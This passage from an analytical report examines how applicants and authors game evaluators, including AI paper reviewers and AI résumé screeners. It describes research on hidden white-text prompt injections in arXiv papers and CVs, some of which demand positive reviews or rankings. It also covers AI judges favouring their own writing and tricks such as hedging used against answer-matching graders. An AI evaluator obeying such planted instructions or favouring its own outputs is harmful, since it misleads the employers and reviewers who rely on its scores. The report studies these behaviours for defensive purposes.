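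The best test would be to have human reviewers score both versions of each paper, with no reviewer knowing that a second version exists. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that experts would judge the rephrased papers to be about as good as the originals. If human scores rose as much as the AI's, the higher scores would reflect either a weakness of peer review in general or a real improvement in the papers.

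### How AI reviewers compare with human ones

Human reviewers are an unreliable standard of comparison. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, two committees judged the same papers independently, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In the data Hatzel and colleagues used, the correlation between human scores for the same paper was only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

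Qwen3.6-35B did about as well, with a correlation of 0.28 between its scores and human ones. But this overstates the agreement, because the researchers matched each AI review with the closest human review of the same paper. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best combination of model and instruction missed the average human score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5.

Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores at ICLR 2026, which is low but no lower than the agreement among the human reviewers in their sample. The AI reviewers' scores agreed much more with each other (0.49). The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, against 4.3 for people. Yang and colleagues report a much higher correlation between AI and human scores, about 0.6, for 64 papers from earlier years. They compared the AI scores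 with the average of several human reviews, which is less noisy than a single review, and those papers and reviews may also have been in the models' training data.

Human scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted better than AI scores did. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This may be partly because the people making the decisions read the reviews and could discount those that looked machine-written. But participants in a survey at AAAI 2026 preferred AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, though they also thought the AI was more likely to make technical errors itself.

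Baumann and colleagues' main argument for human reviewers is that they make different mistakes from one another, so gaming one reviewer won't necessarily work on the next, whereas one rewrite can raise a paper's scores from several AI models. The experiments support the claim about AI, but nobody has run the equivalent test on people. Human reviewers may share weaknesses too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the field, cites research on human reviewers and AI judges that found they were sensitive to things like citations, style and framing.

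### Cover letters from different models

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied whether it matters which AI model a job applicant uses. They matched ten real job advertisements with 50 real CVs each. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10. Differences in score between a candidate's eleven applications for the same job could not come from the candidate's qualifications.

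When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run for free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

Even small differences can decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues split the candidates for each job into a stronger and a weaker half, based on each evaluator's scores for the CVs alone, and gave the two halves letters written by different models. In the worst combination, Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the stronger half and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker half, and about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places on the shortlist because of the choice of model. Another two or so would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model,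 because adding a letter always reshuffles some candidates.

The evaluators most rewarded letters that were close in meaning to the job advertisement, with readability a distant second. A relevant letter should resemble the advertisement to some extent, but so will one that merely copies its vocabulary. Measurable habits of style explained nearly all of the differences between the models, so the evaluators were probably not responding to some hidden signature.

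Some evaluators also favoured their own writing. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average for the same candidate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. Pagan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu et al. in which models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67–82% of the time. In another study they cite, by Saraf et al., attaching a model's name to a text changed how often evaluators preferred it, even when the label was false.

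Pagan and colleagues did not ask human recruiters to judge the letters. None of the candidates had applied for the job, and even the stronger ones averaged less than 5 out of 10, so the results may not hold for excellent applicants. The ranking of models will also date quickly, as OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o-mini. That model came second when evaluators saw only the letter and fell below average when they also saw the CV.

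### Hidden instructions

A submitter can also insert text meant for the evaluator that a human reader may never notice. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that controlled studies have found that concealed instructions can change AI reviews of papers, and that altering only the figures can too.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) invented ten résumés for an IT support job and had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank them. They tested the effect of inserting text into the applications that added no qualifications but either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them.

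When all ten candidates had the same experience and only one résumé contained such text, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that résumé about four places higher, whether the text was praise or an instruction. GPT-4o-mini ranked it 0.6 places higher for praise and 2.4 for an instruction. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage shrank as more candidates included such text, and almost vanished once about 80% did.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when candidates are alike and few attempt manipulation. But if the candidates are equally good, manipulation harms only the other applicants. It harms the employer when the pool is mixed, which they also tested, using five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years.

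In the mixed pool, praise helped less on average, as their conclusion implies. But direct instructions moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with about four in the uniform pool. If the ranking otherwise followed experience, this would take a typical weaker candidate from eighth place to first or second. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such text. The effect of crowding should persist with newer models, because only one of ten candidates can come first.

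## How applicants and authors have adapted so far

In the experiments on AI evaluators, researchers wrote the flattering abstracts and hidden instructions themselves. Outside those experiments, some applicants and authors change what they submit because they expect an AI to judge it, but many more use AI to write no matter who the judge will be. A student who has a chatbot write an essay for a human admissions officer is not adapting to an AI evaluator, so the popularity of such essays is not evidence that people are gaming AI evaluators.

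### What people do when they expect an AI judge

Job applicants rarely know how an AI evaluator works, so they have to guess what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of these guesses, with 13,342 participants. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half expected an AI assessor and half expected a human one. On seven-point scales, those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82).

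The effect also appeared when something was at stake. In another study, 1,789 people applied to join a real pool of research participants by ranking eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each one described them. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them typically ranked the analytical qualities about half a place higher. In a later version, some participants expected an AI to handle the first stages and a person to make the final decision, which is how some employers describe their hiring. The effect was smaller for this group but still present.

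Nobody had told participants what the AI would reward. Goergen and colleagues tested whether participants' guesses about this explained how they presented themselves to the AI by changing those guesses. When participants first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, they presented themselves much as they did to a human judge. When they had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as even less analytical than they did to a human judge.

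People therefore respond to what they believe the rule is, whereas the strategic classification model assumes that they know it. Their belief may be wrong. For example, an applicant for a social work job who stresses logic over empathy could lose points if the evaluator rewards closeness to the job advertisement, as the evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' experiment did.

People may even adapt to an AI evaluator that doesn't exist. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through a hiring company's game-based tests. The company's software doesn't use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works. The company had not told applicants who or what would assess them, but on average they suspected an algorithm more than a human. The more they suspected an algorithm, the more they said they had adapted their behaviour. The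 correlation was only 0.12, however, and people's reports of their own behaviour are not very reliable.

Applicants who describe themselves differently to an AI could change their chances of getting a job. In a study by Goergen and colleagues, participants described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and many faced a different assessor the second time. At the first stage, they rated their approach at 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking if nobody was assessing them, 5.60 if they expected a person and 5.85 if they expected an AI. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted everyone above 6, 27% of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them.

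That figure is best read as an illustration. The cutoff is close to the average answer, so a small shift moves many people across it, although the researchers found similar patterns with other cutoffs. Some people would also cross it by chance, because people rarely give the same answers twice. An employer with a fixed number of places would see less change, since a shift that everyone makes doesn't change the ranking. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), a press release about the research, warns that employers may lose diversity in thinking styles and personality. This is possible, but the studies did not follow anyone into a job.

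### Hidden text in papers and CVs

Hidden instructions are the plainest sign that someone is trying to game an AI evaluator, because they are useless against a human reader. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put such instructions into papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes a search for typical phrases that found 18 papers with instructions in white or microscopic type. Ten simply demanded a positive review. Three gave the model a detailed outline that specified which strengths to praise and limited criticism to trivial points such as the formatting of figures.

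Seven of the 18 used identical wording, and Lin takes this kind of repetition as a sign that authors copied the trick from one another. Gaming would spread this way if people imitated others without knowing the rule.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the instruction as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work, which many journals and conferences forbid. Lin rejects this defence because an instruction to review a different paper would expose a lazy reviewer just as well, without benefiting the author.

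The count of 18 is a minimum and can't be turned into a rate, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they send to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. It is also unclear whether the instructions helped anyone. Laboratory studies have found large effects, but in Lin's trial, hidden instructions made no difference when the user asked the model for a critical review.

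*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. A program looked for text that a person could not see, such as white letters on a white background, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. Together they flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

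More than 90% of these contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The shares that Zhang and colleagues report imply that only about 140 CVs, or roughly 7 in every 10,000, tried to give the evaluator instructions. Hidden keywords also work on older software that only searches for words, and applicants were already using them in 2019. Most of the 1% may therefore have little to do with language models.

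In the data set that goes back furthest, the share of CVs using the trick was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. This is less alarming than the noticeable increase over the past one to two years that the paper's abstract describes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. The number of such CVs may still be growing, because people are sending more applications.

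The count could be too high or too low. When Zhang and colleagues checked flagged CVs by hand, they estimated that 86% contained deliberate manipulation. They also checked 100 CVs that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out many misses. The detectors passed 61,151 CVs in this test, so a 1% miss rate would mean about 600 more CVs with hidden text, compared with the 793 that the main detector flagged. The researchers also had no information on hiring decisions, so they could not test whether hidden text helped.

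### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

The best data on AI writing come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Humans choose whom to hire. The site ranks applications mostly by the freelancer's reputation and does not use the content of the proposals.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score about 1.6 million proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the particular job. Employers never saw these scores.

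Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, writing a tailored proposal took a little effort. Freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, and those who took longer wrote more tailored ones. Among freelancers who were hired, those with more tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore learn something from a tailored proposal even if its content was unremarkable, because careless freelancers wouldn't have bothered to write it.

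| | January 2021 to November 2022 | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that would raise the chance of being hired as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About 0 |

Employers had good reason to pay less attention to the proposals in 2024, since tailoring no longer predicted good work. The proposals varied more than before, because some freelancers used AI and others did not. Those written with the site's own AI tool averaged a score of 11.9, which few people had reached by hand. Among these, the proposals freelancers had spent more time on were less tailored.

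An evaluator is usually worse off when some people can adapt to it more easily than others. On Freelancer.com, though, this difference helped employers, because better workers found it easier to write a good proposal. AI made it easy for everyone to tailor a proposal, which removed the difference employers had relied on.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by using the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Price mattered more in the simulation, and able freelancers tend to charge more. Average pay fell by 5%, so employers were no worse off overall.

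These figures describe an extreme case. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the effect on hiring up to then was probably smaller. The researchers also inferred "ability" in the simulation from the prices freelancers asked and the time they spent on applications. If that time is a poor guide to ability, the estimates will be wrong.

### The site's own writing tool

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a proposal with one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared freelancers with and without access, using applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. The judges were again human employers, who couldn't see which proposals came from the tool.

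Using the tool made proposals more tailored, by 1.36 standard deviations on a measure of how many keywords they shared with the job post. It also seems to have raised the chance that an employer would contact the freelancer, by 3.6 percentage points from an average of 7.0%. But this result is significant only at the 10% level, and the advantage faded after two months. The comparison is also harder to make because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool came out, so freelancers without access to the tool could use GPT-4 instead.

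Employers' behaviour changed more clearly. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring a proposal and being contacted weakened by 51%, although only 17% of proposals came from the tool. Employers also relied slightly more on freelancers' past reviews, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Freelancers who had written the least tailored proposals gained most from the AI drafting tool, and the improvement was 27% smaller for the best writers. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. A given freelancer was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on a draft, but that may be because people edit more carefully when a job suits them.

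### Admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy at an American university between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote five essays, which human admissions officers read. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

Many applicants signed it and used AI anyway. A commercial detector classed at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025 (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so it probably rarely flags human-written ones. It may well miss some AI-written essays, and the count leaves out applicants who used AI only for parts of an essay.

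The essays got better, especially in grammar, style and clarity. Some of this improvement may be closer to fuller reporting than to gaming, for instance if AI helps an applicant with weak English express good ideas. But in 2023 and 2024, the programme was less likely to admit people who used AI. Each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. This gap fell to 1.5 points when Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 other facts about the applicants, such as grades and test scores, and rose to 2.6 points when they compared applicants whose essays were equally good.

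The adjustment removed four-fifths of the original difference, so something the researchers could not observe may explain the rest. An experiment with five admissions officers makes a real penalty more plausible. When shown one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

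Officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected AI had written. Once the researchers accounted for this suspicion, whether AI had actually written an essay made no measurable difference to its rating. According to the detector, humans had written about a third of the essays that officers thought were more likely AI-written, so some honest applicants were probably marked down too.

Some models favour their own writing, so if universities replaced human readers with AI, using AI to write essays could improve applicants' chances of admission, though it now seems to reduce them.

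### Why AI writing spread and hidden text did not

Hiding keywords in a CV takes about a minute, yet only around 1% of applicants do it, and the share was no higher in late 2025 than before ChatGPT. The share of applicants submitting AI-written essays rose from almost none to a majority in three years. The strategic classification model predicts that easier forms of gaming spread more widely and quickly, which fits the rise in AI-written essays but not the continued rarity of hidden keywords.

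Risk is probably part of the explanation. An employer who finds white text in a CV has proof of intent, whereas an applicant can deny having used a chatbot. AI also saves hours of work, whether or not it raises the score. Much of the growth in its use might therefore have happened even if nobody had wanted to game anything, so the essays are a weaker test of the prediction than they appear.

Data from Freelancer.com is better evidence that reported inputs change while quality stays the same. Average tailoring scores rose by 45%, but the share of jobs that freelancers completed hardly changed. The data also supports the prediction that people first alter the inputs that are easiest to change, since a proposal takes seconds to generate and a record of good reviews takes years to build.

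The prediction that people who can game evaluators most easily gain most holds when the difficulty of gaming stays the same. But the new tool reduced that difficulty most for weak writers, who then improved most. Applicants in the technology industry hid text in their CVs about as often as everyone else, though they might be expected to know most about screening software. None of these studies varied how much applicants stood to gain, so they can't show whether people game more when the reward is larger.

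The adaptation that matters most for AI evaluators is also the hardest to count. If an author tests an abstract on a language model and rewrites it until the score goes up, the resulting paper looks like any other well-edited paper. The laboratory results suggest that this works, and it is much less risky than white text. It could already be far more common than hidden instructions, and none of these studies would have detected it.

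## Choosing inputs that are hard to fake

An author who rewrites an abstract until a language model scores it highly leaves no trace, so the people running an evaluation can't expect to catch everyone who does this. But they can decide in advance which inputs to score and how much weight to give each one, and those choices determine how much people can gain from gaming the evaluation.

### How much weight a manipulable input deserves

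Frankel and Kartik's model, in which people submit their natural action plus some gaming, gives an exact answer when there is only one input. Suppose that input is

x = merit + b × gaming ability

where b is the weight the evaluator puts on it. People game more when the input counts for more. Merit and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The evaluator estimates a person's merit as b × x, and the mean squared error of this estimate is

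(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from giving merit too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. An evaluator that fitted its rule to data from before anyone gamed would choose b = 1, because the input still equalled merit. Once people responded, its error would be 1, no better than if it ignored the input and gave everyone the average score.

Most evaluators would notice the problem and refit the rule to the new data. When people respond to a weight of b, the weight that best fits their submissions is 1/(1 + b²), so refitting lowers the weight from 1 to 0.5. People then game less, so the next refit raises it to 0.8. The one after lowers it to 0.61, and it eventually settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.318.

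An evaluator that anticipates how people will respond, and picks the b that minimises the formula, chooses a lower weight of 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.289. The table splits the error into the part caused by gaming obscuring merit and the part caused by misusing the remaining information.

| Weight | Error because gaming obscures merit | Error from misusing the input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
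| 1.00 (ignores gaming) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.68 (keeps refitting) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (commits in advance) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0 (ignores the input) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a weight of 0.68, the evaluator makes the best use of the submissions it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no damage. The lower weight also makes people game less, which makes every submission more informative.

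Keeping the weight low is hard. When people respond to a weight of 0.59, they game so little that their submissions would justify a weight of 0.74. An analyst who refits the rule will want to raise the weight, and the gaming will return. Competition also pushes the weight up. As Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that makes too little use of credit data is at a disadvantage to other banks, so a market with many evaluators should end up at the refitted weight. Employers who screen the same applicants are probably in a similar position.

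Underweighting also can't undo the damage from gaming. If gaming becomes twice as easy, the lowest achievable error rises to 0.46, even with the best weight, which falls to 0.42. Committing in advance helps more in some cases where people with little merit game the most, as might happen if sellers of shoddy products buy the most fake reviews. Underweighting can be a mistake if the evaluator values gaming ability for its own sake, as a university might value a talent for preparing for exams.

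### Building measured gaming costs into a rule

An evaluator with several inputs can also shift weight from one to another. Ball (2020), whose work Frankel and Kartik summarise, studies how to combine several inputs into one score when people differ in how well they can game each one. Under certain conditions, the best rule gives every input less weight than an evaluator that keeps refitting would.

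Common statistical methods can give more weight to inputs that are easy to fake. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulated a rule with two inputs, where the more predictive one was eight times easier to manipulate. LASSO, a popular method that simplifies a rule by dropping its weaker inputs, dropped the input that was hard to fake, because it had only data from before anyone gamed the rule, and in those data that input predicted less well.

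An alternative is to measure how hard each input is to manipulate and account for this when choosing the weights. In the model, a person changes each input by its weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. The method then looks for the weights that predict best after everyone has made these changes. This applies the same idea as choosing 0.59 in advance to many inputs.

The costs came from the Kenyan experiment in which an app paid people to change one phone habit at a time. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their phone use that they belonged to a particular group, such as people with high incomes. The table compares the standard rule for guessing income with the robust one.

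| Behaviour | Gaming cost (sending a text = 1) | Payment per action, standard rule | Payment per action, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a call | 14 | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
| Sending a text | 1 | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| Receiving a text | 1.1 | +0.07 cents | 0 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 1.6 | 0 | −0.12 cents |

The robust rule cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters but the weight on calls by only an eighth. When participants were fully informed about the rule, the typical gap between what the app paid them and what it should have paid them was $4.13 with robust rules and $4.64 with standard ones, across all the characteristics the app predicted. For income alone, the difference between robust and standard rules was small enough to be due to chance.

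Disclosing the standard rules reduced accuracy by 23%, while switching to robust rules and disclosing those reduced it by only 9.3%, though both figures are imprecise. In weeks when nobody had a reason to game them, the robust rules were only about 2% less accurate than the standard ones.

This is good evidence that the approach works with real people, but in an easy setting. Each rule used at most three inputs, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The model was also better at ranking rules than at predicting their accuracy. It overestimated how much gaming would harm the standard rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

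An evaluator that can't run such an experiment may manage with a rough guess at gaming costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report asking people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule for income based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference.

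### Rules that reward real effort

Lowering the weight on an input discourages gaming, but it can also discourage improvement. If a school stopped counting exams, students would have no reason to cheat on them, but they would also study less. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) therefore examines when an evaluator can choose weights that lead people to put their effort into improving.

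In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. A student who wants the highest possible mark on just one of the two does better by cheating or copying than by studying.

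But if the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between a third and two-thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, cheating adds 2.4 points an hour while studying still adds 2, so students will cheat.

Balanced weights work here because a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, to match one hour of studying. If new software raises the return on cheating and copying to 5 points an hour, the student needs only 48 minutes, and no choice of weights will make studying worthwhile. The teacher then has to find another input, such as an oral exam.

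A sensible scoring rule never lowers the score of someone whose inputs have all improved. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no such rule can induce the desired effort if people can replace it with less of some other effort and do at least as well on every input. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the inputs can induce it, so a more complicated formula has no advantage for this purpose. An efficient algorithm finds the weights.

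Evaluators should look for inputs that rise together when quality improves, but that gaming raises only one at a time. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food will bring both good reviews and visitors. A review website should therefore count both.

The result assumes that the evaluator knows what each kind of effort achieves and that people respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who only partly understand the rule.

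### Why this takes causal knowledge

To reward improvement, an evaluator has to distinguish inputs that produce the quality it is judging from those that merely accompany it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Good programmers contribute more, perhaps because contributing makes people better programmers, in which case rewarding it leads to improvement. But if good programmers contribute more because they enjoy it, applicants who contribute to impress the company will be no better at the job.

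The company's records could look the same in both cases, since they show only that skill and contributions go together. Miller and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. Designing rules that reliably induce improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which, because any method that could do the first could also be used to do the second. Intuition is a poor substitute for causal analysis, as the paper's example of rewarding punctuality shows. The evidence suggests that such rewards don't make workers more productive, even though they sound as if they should.

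Whether scoring an input encourages improvement or gaming depends on how hard the input is to fake, as well as on whether it causes the quality being judged. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding it leads pupils to learn if studying is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which the evaluator scores only a consequence of the quality, and people still improve because changing the cause and the consequence together is easier than faking the consequence alone.

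Data from before the rule existed may be of little help in telling which inputs affect quality. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) notes that an input with no effect on quality can be a by-product of one that does affect it, so the two rise and fall together. They stop doing so once people start changing one without the other. A company that hired some of the new open-source contributors and followed their work could find out whether contributing had made them better programmers.

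### What Medicare changed in 2024

Medicare has tried changing its inputs too. In version 28 of its risk model (V28), which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026, it dropped or merged some of the diagnoses that private insurers recorded most often. According to Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, an analysis from Georgetown University, these diagnoses had raised payments without a corresponding increase in care. An insurer gains nothing by recording a diagnosis that no longer affects the payment, or a severe form of an illness that pays the same as the mild one. (The hospital reform of 2008 had gone the other way, by splitting heart failure into codes with different prices.)

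MedPAC estimates that the new V28 model lowered coding intensity in private plans by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. Yet it expects the gap with traditional Medicare to shrink by only about 4 points between 2024 and 2026, so it must expect coding intensity to grow by roughly a point a year apart from V28's effect. Correa and Patil report that V28 had the largest effect on the insurers that coded most intensely, as a change aimed at gaming should.

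They doubt the improvement will last. Companies already sell training courses, coding manuals and AI tools designed for V28, and insurers still earn more by recording more diagnoses. Some of the apparent improvement comes from MedPAC's correction of its earlier estimates rather than from V28.

Another approach is to demand better evidence for each diagnosis. For 2027, CMS proposed to ignore diagnoses that an insurer adds after reviewing a patient's chart unless the insurer can link them to a visit. This would make gaming harder, because an insurer would need a record of an appointment as well as a person or software to search old charts. CMS expected the change to reduce payments by 1.53% and save $7.12 billion in 2027. When Correa and Patil wrote, CMS could still change or withdraw the proposal after hearing objections.

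They suggest that V28 and this proposal together could nearly eliminate the financial effect of extra coding. That looks optimistic given their own figures, since MedPAC attributes $22 billion of payments in 2026 to coding even with V28 fully in place, and $7 billion is only a third of that. Insurers could also arrange more home visits, because diagnoses from health risk assessments would still be linked to an appointment.

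### Why an equal cut favours the heaviest coders

Medicare's older remedy reduces every private plan's risk scores by 5.9% without changing the inputs. The cut would be fair if all insurers exaggerated equally. The table shows the results when insurers exaggerate by different amounts, for members whose true risk score is 1.0.

| How the insurer codes | Recorded score | Score after the 5.9% cut |
|---|---|---|
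| Accurately | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2% too high | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 6.3% too high | 1.063 | 1.00 |
| 20% too high | 1.20 | 1.13 |

After the cut, an insurer that codes 2% too high receives 4% less than it should, while one that codes 20% too high receives 13% more. An insurer has to exaggerate by 6.3% to be paid correctly. The cut gives careful insurers a reason to start exaggerating and hardly discourages those that already exaggerate, because an extra diagnosis still brings in 94% of what it did before.

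The cut multiplies a manipulable input by 0.941, which is barely below 1, and lowers the whole payment, including the part that depends on age and sex. The underweighting that Frankel and Kartik recommend would instead reduce the reward for each additional diagnosis and return the money to everyone as a higher basic payment. In the table, the cut narrows the gap between the last insurer and the second from 0.18 to 0.17, while a weight of 0.59 on the difference from an average score would narrow it to 0.11.

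The drawback for Medicare is that insurers would have a strong reason to avoid enrolling sick people if they received only 59% of the extra cost of treating them. Risk scores exist to solve this problem.

The history of the cut supports the arithmetic. The cut took full effect in 2018, and for two years the remaining excess from coding was about 4%. Correa and Patil report that it had risen to about 10% by 2022 and 2023. CMS has the legal power to make a larger cut but, according to MedPAC, has never used it. A larger cut applied equally to all insurers would save money, but insurers would then have to exaggerate more to break even. A cut that varied with each insurer's coding intensity would avoid this, if CMS could measure that intensity well enough to defend the result.

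### What an AI evaluator could score instead

The operator of an AI evaluator can measure how hard it is to game much more easily than an economist using a phone app can. The operator can have a language model rewrite a sample of submissions and record how much each kind of edit changes the score. The experiments on AI reviewers used this method, and an operator could use their results to decide where to begin.

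When Li, Wang and colleagues told the evaluator to disregard presentation, rewriting remained about as effective. Keeping the prose away from the model that assigns the score should be safer. One model could extract the facts from a paper, such as the number of datasets, the methods it was compared with and the size of the differences, and a second could score only that list. A paper that described its two datasets as "complementary data regimes" would then get credit for two datasets. The rewriting experiments did not test this design, and authors might learn to write in ways that mislead the extracting model.

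For computational research, an evaluator could also run the authors' code. Rewording a paper cannot change the code's output. Re-running it would expose invented numbers, but not authors who tried ten datasets and reported the best two. It also takes far more work than reading a PDF and doesn't help with patient studies or surveys.

Where the right answer is known in advance, the evaluator can compare submissions with it. In "answer matching", a language model checks whether a free-text answer agrees with a reference answer, so it doesn't have to judge how convincing the answer sounds. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple tricks could fool it. Two models answered about 3,600 exam questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and four small models graded the answers.

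The answering models then used three tricks: padding their answers, hedging with several possible answers when they were unsure, and giving the correct answer first but contradicting it later. For the last trick, the researchers supplied the options. Average scores mostly fell, and even answers that contained the correct solution tended to lose marks if they later contradicted it.

The graders were harder to fool when they had to mark answers right or wrong than when they could give partial credit. Khatore and colleagues support this with the share of tricks that succeeded, but that comparison is uneven because they counted even a tiny rise in score as a success under partial credit. Their average scores are better evidence. On one set of science questions, hedging raised the average score of the answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, in seven of eight comparisons with partial credit and in three of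 eight without it, though nearly all these gains were small.

The choice of grader could matter more than the tricks. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four graders, was so lenient that it sometimes marked every answer in a group as correct.

These results are encouraging for skills tests, where an employer can write the answers beforehand. But nobody adjusted the tricks in response to the grades. Repeated adjustment made rewriting far more effective against AI reviewers, so answer matching might do worse against submitters who can rehearse. Answer matching also can't assess a new scientific result or a career history, which have no reference answer.

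### What an evaluator loses by discarding inputs

Dropping every manipulable input is simpler than reweighting them, but it discards useful information, because most inputs can be faked and still have some value. In the one-input example, ignoring the input raises the error from 0.289 to 1, because the input still contains a great deal of information about merit even after people have gamed it.

Björkegren and colleagues used their Kenyan data to simulate the simple approach of excluding the most manipulable habits. This made the rules harder to game but in some cases less accurate, because several useful predictors were easy to change. For example, the average battery level of a person's phone was among the most predictive measures, but people can raise it by charging their phones more often. With strict exclusions, the standard method sometimes selected none of the remaining inputs. Keeping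 manipulable inputs but giving them less weight worked better.

An input can lose all its value, as tailored proposals did on Freelancer.com, where an employer would lose little by ignoring them. But an employer who relies on past reviews instead will turn away able newcomers who have had no chance to prove themselves.

Inputs that are hard to fake can lead to wasteful gaming. If insurers paid for anaemia after childbirth only when the patient had received a blood transfusion, hospitals could no longer raise a bill by finding a low reading in a laboratory report, but they could do so by giving a transfusion to a woman who didn't need one. German hospitals could gain from an unnecessary hour of ventilation in the same way.

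## Keeping the rule secret, adding randomness and retraining

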